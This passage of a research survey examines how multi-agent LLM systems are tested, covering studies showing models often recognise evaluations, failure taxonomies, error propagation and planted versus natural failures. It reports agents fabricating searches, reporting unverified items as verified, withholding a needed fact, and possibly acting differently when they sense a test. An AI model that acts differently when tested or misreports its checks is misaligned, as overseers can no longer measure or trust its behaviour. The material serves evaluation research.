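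### Whether models recognise the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A reviewing agent that suspects a test might look harder for a planted mistake, so the test would understate how often it accepts wrong drafts in real use. It might instead take less care because it thinks its actions have no consequences.

In most measurements, models sort transcripts into tests and real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 transcripts. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents' transcripts, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 transcripts and found scores from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of three large companies did better than its predecessors.

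The researchers also found that the model that wrote a transcript affects how real it looks. In one experiment, the choice of model explained about 11% of the variation in how much real conversations seemed like tests. All six judge models rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic. The effect remained when the researchers replaced up to nine messages at the end of a conversation, so OpenAI's method, which replaces only the final reply, probably doesn't remove it. A replayed handoff could have a similar problem if the upstream messages come from a different model than the one that would send them in actual use.

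These scores show what models can do when someone asks them. A model at work may never consider the question, or may consider it without saying so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found an internal signal that separated test prompts from real ones in all six open-weight models they examined, with scores above 0.7 at the best layer. The two groups of prompts also differed in subject and style, which may have raised those scores. At least 93.9% of each model's responses to test prompts showed no sign of awareness in the text. The internal signal was only weakly related to what the model wrote, so a tester can't rule out recognition just because the agent never mentions a test.

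Evidence that recognition changes behaviour is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments by Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), who changed this kind of internal signal and found that models' compliance with harmful requests changed too. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that a reasoning model behaves much the same whether or not it says it is being tested. These results may not conflict, since an internal signal is not the same as a stated belief. The same paper also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

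All of that evidence concerns tests in general. The main gap is that none of these papers measures whether a receiver is more likely to suspect a test when a message from another agent is synthetic than when it is real, or whether it acts differently as a result. Two other papers address related questions. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that 15 models treated the interaction as a test in 2.7% of cases when a cue came from the user and 0.9% when it came from a tool. This suggests that the channel may matter, but no cue came from another agent. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether eight models can tell when someone has inserted text into their earlier turns. Spotting an altered message from someone else is a different task, because the receiver has no words of its own to compare it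 with.

Live messages from other agents don't necessarily convince an agent that a situation is real. In *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026), five agents assigned work in a simulated company by writing to one another, and they often stated that they were in an evaluation. The new messages were live, but the company was invented and its history was planted, which may have revealed the test.

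The agents also doubted each other. In 82 of the runs, a model judge counted 187 cases in which an agent suspected or concluded that another was being untruthful. About half were about what someone had said or agreed to earlier. The judge didn't check whether these beliefs were correct. A synthetic message that doesn't fit the earlier conversation could raise the same kind of doubt, and a tester might then mistake the agent's distrust of the sender for recognition that it is being tested.

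Agents can also mistake real use for a test. Taraz and colleagues cite an incident report from the UK AI Security Institute about agents that were acting on the real internet but repeatedly reasoned that they might be in a simulation. So more realistic test messages would not guarantee that an agent holds the same beliefs in a test as in real use.

A tester could measure the effect for handoffs by taking recorded messages with natural errors and writing synthetic ones with the same errors. After each run, a separate copy of the receiver would judge whether the transcript came from a test, so that being asked this couldn't influence the original answer. The handoffs should come from a system in ordinary use, because a benchmark question may look like a test whatever message accompanies it.

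### What a report must state

He and colleagues recommend recording when evidence arrived in every run, matching each claim to the runs that can support it, separating prevention from later correction, and validating automatic judges. Gurram's results and the work on evaluation awareness add further requirements. For others to check a claim about an injected message, the report should state:

- the exact false message, who or what wrote it, where it entered the system, and how many receivers actually read it;
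- the result of matching runs without the false message;
- what would refute the message, and how many runs had that evidence before first use, after it or never, with unclear cases counted separately;
- the number of adoptions in each of those groups, and whether the agent later corrected itself or undid the effects;
- how the scoring works, what correct answer it relies on, and how often it errs, including in runs where the receiver rejected the false message;
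- the receiver's model, instructions, tools and history, and any measurement of whether it recognised the test.

A claim about how often the failure happens in use also needs the frequency of such messages there.

In an invented example, a tester changes the conclusions of 200 recorded drafts and confirms that the reviewing agent reads them all. The agent has to search for its own sources. In 120 runs it finds the refuting passage before answering, and it repeats the wrong conclusion in 18 of them. In the other 80 runs it finds the passage too late or not at all, and repeats the wrong conclusion every time. With the original drafts, it is wrong in 6 of 200 runs. The agent repeats the wrong conclusion in 49% of all runs with changed drafts, but in only 15% of those where it had seen the refuting passage before answering. Better searching would probably help this agent more than a warning to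 distrust the drafts.

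## Failures recorded without injection

A tester needs to know what mistakes agents make when none are injected in order to write synthetic messages that resemble real ones, or to reweight test results by type of error. Researchers have published several collections of such mistakes, taken from the logs of multi-agent systems. Most of the logs come from benchmark tasks, not everyday use.

### Two collections of failures

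*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) lists 14 failure modes in its Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Six experts read 150 logs, averaging over 15,000 lines each, from five systems that wrote software or solved mathematics problems. They started without a list and named the failures they saw until further logs revealed no new kinds of failure. Three annotators then independently labelled five logs per round, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. After three rounds, their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

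OpenAI's o1 model then applied the list to 1,642 logs from seven systems. On logs that the experts had labelled, it found 77% of the failures they had marked. The published frequencies therefore depend mostly on a model that misses some failures. The most common failures were repeating a step (15.7%), acting in a way that doesn't match the agent's own reasoning (13.2%) and not recognising that the task is finished (12.4%). The percentages for the 14 types of failure add up to 100%, so they are shares of all labelled failures and don't show how many runs had each problem.

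Two modes that directly concern handoffs look rare. Withholding information made up about 0.8% of failures, and ignoring another agent's input 1.9%. But MAST has no mode for believing a false message. The Birmingham override would probably count as incorrect verification (9.1%), a mode that also covers failed checks unrelated to other agents. A tester therefore can't use these percentages to work out how often real messages are wrong, or in what way.

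Individual logs are more helpful. In one, a supervisor agent told a phone agent to log in with an email address and a password. The phone agent had read documentation saying that the username should be a phone number, but when the login failed, it replied only that the credentials were incorrect and asked for the right ones. The reply was true but left out the fact the supervisor needed, and the supervisor didn't ask. A tester who makes synthetic messages by inserting false statements would never produce this reply.

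The failure modes in MAST also depend on the systems it studied. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that the agents in those systems shared an orchestrator and a workspace. When each agent keeps its own context, the paper finds no counterpart for three of the modes, including step repetition, the most common failure in MAST. That failure may therefore be a poor guide to how agents from different organisations fail.

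The other collection, Who&When, includes only failed runs and records which agent caused each failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) gathered 184 runs on questions that required agents to search the web or read files. They count 127 systems, 126 of which are teams that a single program, CaptainAgent, assembled for individual questions. The remaining system is Magentic-One, which has an orchestrator and four specialist agents.

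In each run, three experts looked for the decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. They spent about 84 hours on this and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first labels, which they settled by discussion. The definition generously assumes that later steps would adapt properly to the correction, even though a reviewing agent can spoil a correct draft and the experts inferred from the logs what would have happened.

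### From a mistake to a wrong answer

A failed run can begin to go wrong before its decisive error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced errors back to their starting points in 95 failed runs, 88 from Who&When and seven from the MAST logs. Claude annotated the logs, with a separate instance for each, and the researchers report no check of its agreement with people. In 59% of the Who&When runs, the starting point Claude identified was within one step of the decisive error that experts had chosen. In 37 of the 88 runs, it was earlier than the decisive error, usually because a plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption.

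In the Who&When runs, errors began early and surfaced late. The median error began 18% of the way through, and the median distance from there to the final output was 67% of the run. Wang and colleagues describe a common path in which one agent forms a false belief, sends it to another agent, and the system then acts on it. They counted how many kinds of system state, including messages, tools and files, the error passed through in each run. It stayed within one kind in 10 runs, reached two in 42, and reached three or more in 43. Because the counts cover more than messages, they don't show exactly how often one agent passed a false belief to another.

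Fabrication, such as claiming to have run a search that never took place, started 26% of the failures. Wrong decisions by agents that had adequate information started 42%, and misread or dropped observations started 11%. A test set containing only invented facts would therefore represent about a quarter of these failures. The proportions varied widely between systems, as the table shows.

| Failed runs | Magentic-One | CaptainAgent |
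|---|---|---|
| Number examined | 29 | 59 |
| Error began as a fabrication | 7% | 39% |
| Error began when the task was set up | 0% | 20% |
| Log contained evidence against the error before the end | 90% | 64% |
| An agent or tool flagged a problem | 41% | 25% |
| Median steps from error to final output | 18 | 5 |

In the CaptainAgent runs that went wrong at the start, the manager gave its team a garbled or different task, so the team never saw the user's real question. An isolated test would usually miss this failure because the tester gives the receiver the correct task. Even a very careful receiver couldn't have spotted the error without also seeing the user's question.

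Wang and colleagues describe the 90% for Magentic-One as unused evidence, but it is the share of runs in which evidence was present, whether or not agents used it. Agents acted on such evidence in seven of all 95 runs. Even if all seven were Magentic-One runs, the evidence would have gone unused in 19 of its 29 failures, or about two-thirds.

Across both systems and the MAST logs, 68 runs contained evidence against the error. In 41 of them, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but continued anyway. For example, one verifier noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. These counts use a looser standard than He and colleagues used for injected faults, since the evidence only had to arrive before the end of the run. In 32 of the 68 runs, the evidence was already present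 when the error began.

In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in Who&When, the immediate cause of failure was a content filter at the model provider, which blocked a call from the orchestrator and ended the run. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Who&When attributes 21 of those 25 failures to an agent other than the orchestrator. Those agents may well have made mistakes earlier, but a tester who copied the errors attributed to them into synthetic messages could be copying errors that did not cause the failure. This finding is more secure than the others because it comes from a text search of the logs, not from a model's judgment.

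### Errors that did no lasting harm

A collection of failed runs leaves out every case in which an agent made a mistake and the system recovered. It therefore overstates the harm a typical mistake does and makes agents look worse at using evidence than they are. Suppose 1,000 runs contain an error and evidence against it. Agents act on the evidence in 800 runs, which succeed, and ignore it in 200, which fail. A researcher who collected only the failures would find that agents ignored the evidence every time, although the true rate is 20%. Wang and colleagues' figures have this problem, because a run in which an agent used the evidence well might have succeeded and so been left out of the sample.

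*MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) examined 258 successful and 1,570 failed runs for local errors that did not decide the outcome on their own. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the errors. Two people checked a sample and both accepted 64 of 73 labels, but they also found 21 errors that the model had missed.

Such errors appeared in 54.3% of the successful runs and 75.2% of the failed ones. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applied MAST to its own agents, found incorrect verification in 14% to 50% of successful runs, depending on the model, and in 66% to 94% of failed ones. A mistake makes failure more likely, but many runs with mistakes still succeed.

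Huang, Narechania and Sinha also recorded the outcome of each error. The table gives their overall shares and the shares for each outcome, calculated from their counts.

| What happened to the error | All (3,044 errors) | Successful runs (225) | Failed runs (2,819) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same agent corrected it | 20.3% | 15.1% | 20.8% |
| The same agent worked around it | 14.3% | 10.2% | 14.6% |
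| The orchestrator intervened | 9.8% | 16.0% | 9.3% |
| Another agent repaired it | 1.4% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| It spread without repair | 17.6% | 22.7% | 17.2% |
| Trivial issue, such as a retry or an action with no effect | 36.6% | 34.2% | 36.8% |

The first four rows add up to 45.8%, but this isn't the share of all mistakes that agents repair, because the study excluded errors that decided the outcome. About 93% of the errors come from failed runs, where repairing one error was not enough to save the task. Surprisingly, errors that spread without repair were more common in the successful runs, possibly because the two columns cover different mixes of systems. One system, HyperAgent, contributed 785 errors and no successful runs.

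The 1.4% is especially relevant to isolated tests because a test of a reviewing agent measures how well it repairs a colleague's work, and very few of the repairs in these systems were of that kind. Reviewers may have been bad at catching errors, or they may have had few chances because the agent that made the mistake usually fixed it first. The shares don't show which explanation is right, but testing the reviewer with wrong drafts could.

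An error can also be wrongly labeled harmless. To check for this, Huang, Narechania and Sinha restored systems to the point of an error and continued twice, once with the original step and once with a correction written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. In four of seven setups, the correction rescued 23 to 46 percentage points more of the failed runs than the original step did. In the other three, the difference was too small to be clear. For MetaGPT, a team of software agents that here answered multiple-choice questions, the correction raised the rescue rate from 1.0% to 47.2%. Either these errors mattered a great deal, or Gemini, which is probably stronger than the models behind the agents, supplied some of the answers in its corrections.

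When continued without changes, failed runs of MathChat, a mathematics system, succeeded 42.1% of the time on one benchmark, and successful Magentic-One runs succeeded again only 36.7% of the time. With so much variation, researchers can't be confident that one mistake in one log decided the result. A single live run is also a poor standard for judging an isolated test, because the next run might end differently.

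### Defects between components

Sometimes the software between agents fails, and the receiving agent gets input that no upstream agent wrote. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 incidents in a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs, some of which pass text to language models. In one incident, a logging bug saved a web server's error page where the next job expected news. The model that read it wrote an industry analysis about a "Hugging Face platform crisis", and the assistant sent this to its user as a routine update. A tester who imagines what an upstream agent might write is unlikely to think of an error page.

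The system had 4,286 unit tests, which almost never caught these incidents. People reading the output discovered about 70% of them. Wu included only incidents that automated checks had missed at first, so these results don't measure how well unit tests catch faults in general. The incidents lasted from 13 hours to 60 days, and the longest occurred where separately built parts met, such as between the code in the repository and the copy in use. Wu and an AI assistant ran the system and also classified its failures, without independent annotators.

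Recorded incidents can still make good tests. Wu reviewed 15 of them and found that the system's automated rules had prevented none, but that the updated rules could stop 87% from happening again. A developer could similarly save each handoff message that caused a failure and replay it to every new version of the receiver.

Missing information between stages can also make an injection experiment misleading. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, studied an early-stage financial audit system with two known defects. The first stage identified each document's type but never passed the type on, so the next stage read bank statements and shipping records as if they were invoices. A later stage was supposed to compare related documents but received none, and reported "pass" every time.

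The researchers gave the system 100 sets of synthetic documents, each in a clean version and a version with one planted error. Their monitors showed the same pattern for both. An investigator who knew only this result might conclude that the system was robust, when it had no means of noticing the errors. Testing the comparison stage alone could also mislead, because the tester would naturally supply the related documents, and the stage might then do its job well. Comparing the isolated test's input with the input logged in the full system would reveal the difference. Boston and colleagues chose a system they knew was defective, so their experiment shows what such defects do but not how common they are.

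An isolated test can have a similar defect if the receiver can reach other agents through a shared file or network, because it may then get messages that the tester didn't supply. The tester therefore needs to verify the isolation.

### Planted failures and natural ones

Labelling natural failures by hand is slow, which makes planted ones attractive. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AEGIS*, produced 9,533 labelled failures automatically. Their method works in four steps:

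1. Run a multi-agent system at temperature zero and keep the tasks that it completes correctly.
2. Choose one or more agents and assign each of them failure modes from MAST.
3. Run the task again while another model either alters what the chosen agent reads or replaces what it writes.
4. If the run now fails, save it with the planted agents and failure modes as its label.

Kong and colleagues argue that these errors are realistic because MAST came from natural failures. But only the types of error come from MAST, and a model told to cause a failure wrote the wording. The collection starts from correct runs, so it leaves out the mistakes that agents make on tasks too hard for them, as happened when Gong and colleagues edited correct drafts. It also keeps only the runs that fail, so it leaves out every planted error from which the system recovered. The collection can be used to train a model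 to diagnose failures, but it can't show how often an error of a given type causes a failure.

Kong and colleagues used Who&When to check whether training on planted failures helps models diagnose natural ones. They trained models on labelled examples from Aegis, then tested how well the models identified the faulty agents in both collections. The table shows F1 scores out of 100, which are high only if a model finds most of the faulty agents and wrongly flags few others.

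| Model | Aegis: before | Aegis: after | Who&When: before | Who&When: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.6 | 60.0 | 40.9 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.8 | 76.5 | 49.9 | 51.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.3 | 64.8 | 27.8 | 45.5 |

All three models improved by more than 30 points on planted failures. Two of them improved by less than 3 points on natural failures, and the third by about 18. Kong and colleagues describe the transfer as strong, which seems inconsistent with the two smaller gains. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct diagnoses, transferred better in one case, raising Qwen2.5-7B's score by 7.9 points on Aegis and 9.9 on Who&When.

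Longer training on the labelled examples kept improving scores on Aegis, but scores on Who&When peaked after two passes through the data and then fell. Kong and colleagues suggest that the models had begun to learn the style of the synthetic errors. They stopped training at two passes partly because of this result, so Who&When was not a fully independent test of the final models. The two collections also cover different tasks and systems, which probably explains some of the gap. Still, a developer who tunes a reviewing agent on planted errors also risks teaching it to recognise the style of those errors.

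Software engineers have faced a similar question about mutants, small artificial faults planted in code to see whether tests catch them. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just et al., 2014) compared mutants with 357 real faults from five open-source programs. Sets of tests that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real faults, even after accounting for how much of the code the tests ran. For 73% of the real faults, tests that exposed the fault also exposed mutants of the common kinds. A developer who relied on those mutants alone could overlook the other 27%.

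This is encouraging for planted errors, but only as a way to make comparisons, since mutants helped to show which of two sets of tests was better, not how many faults a program would have in use. The comparison with messages is also imperfect, because a fault in code has the same effect however natural it looks, while a receiver may respond to how convincing a message is. To run a similar study on handoffs, researchers could rank many receivers by how often planted errors mislead them, then by how often natural errors from the same upstream agents do, and compare the two rankings. If the rankings matched, developers could use planted errors to choose between receivers.
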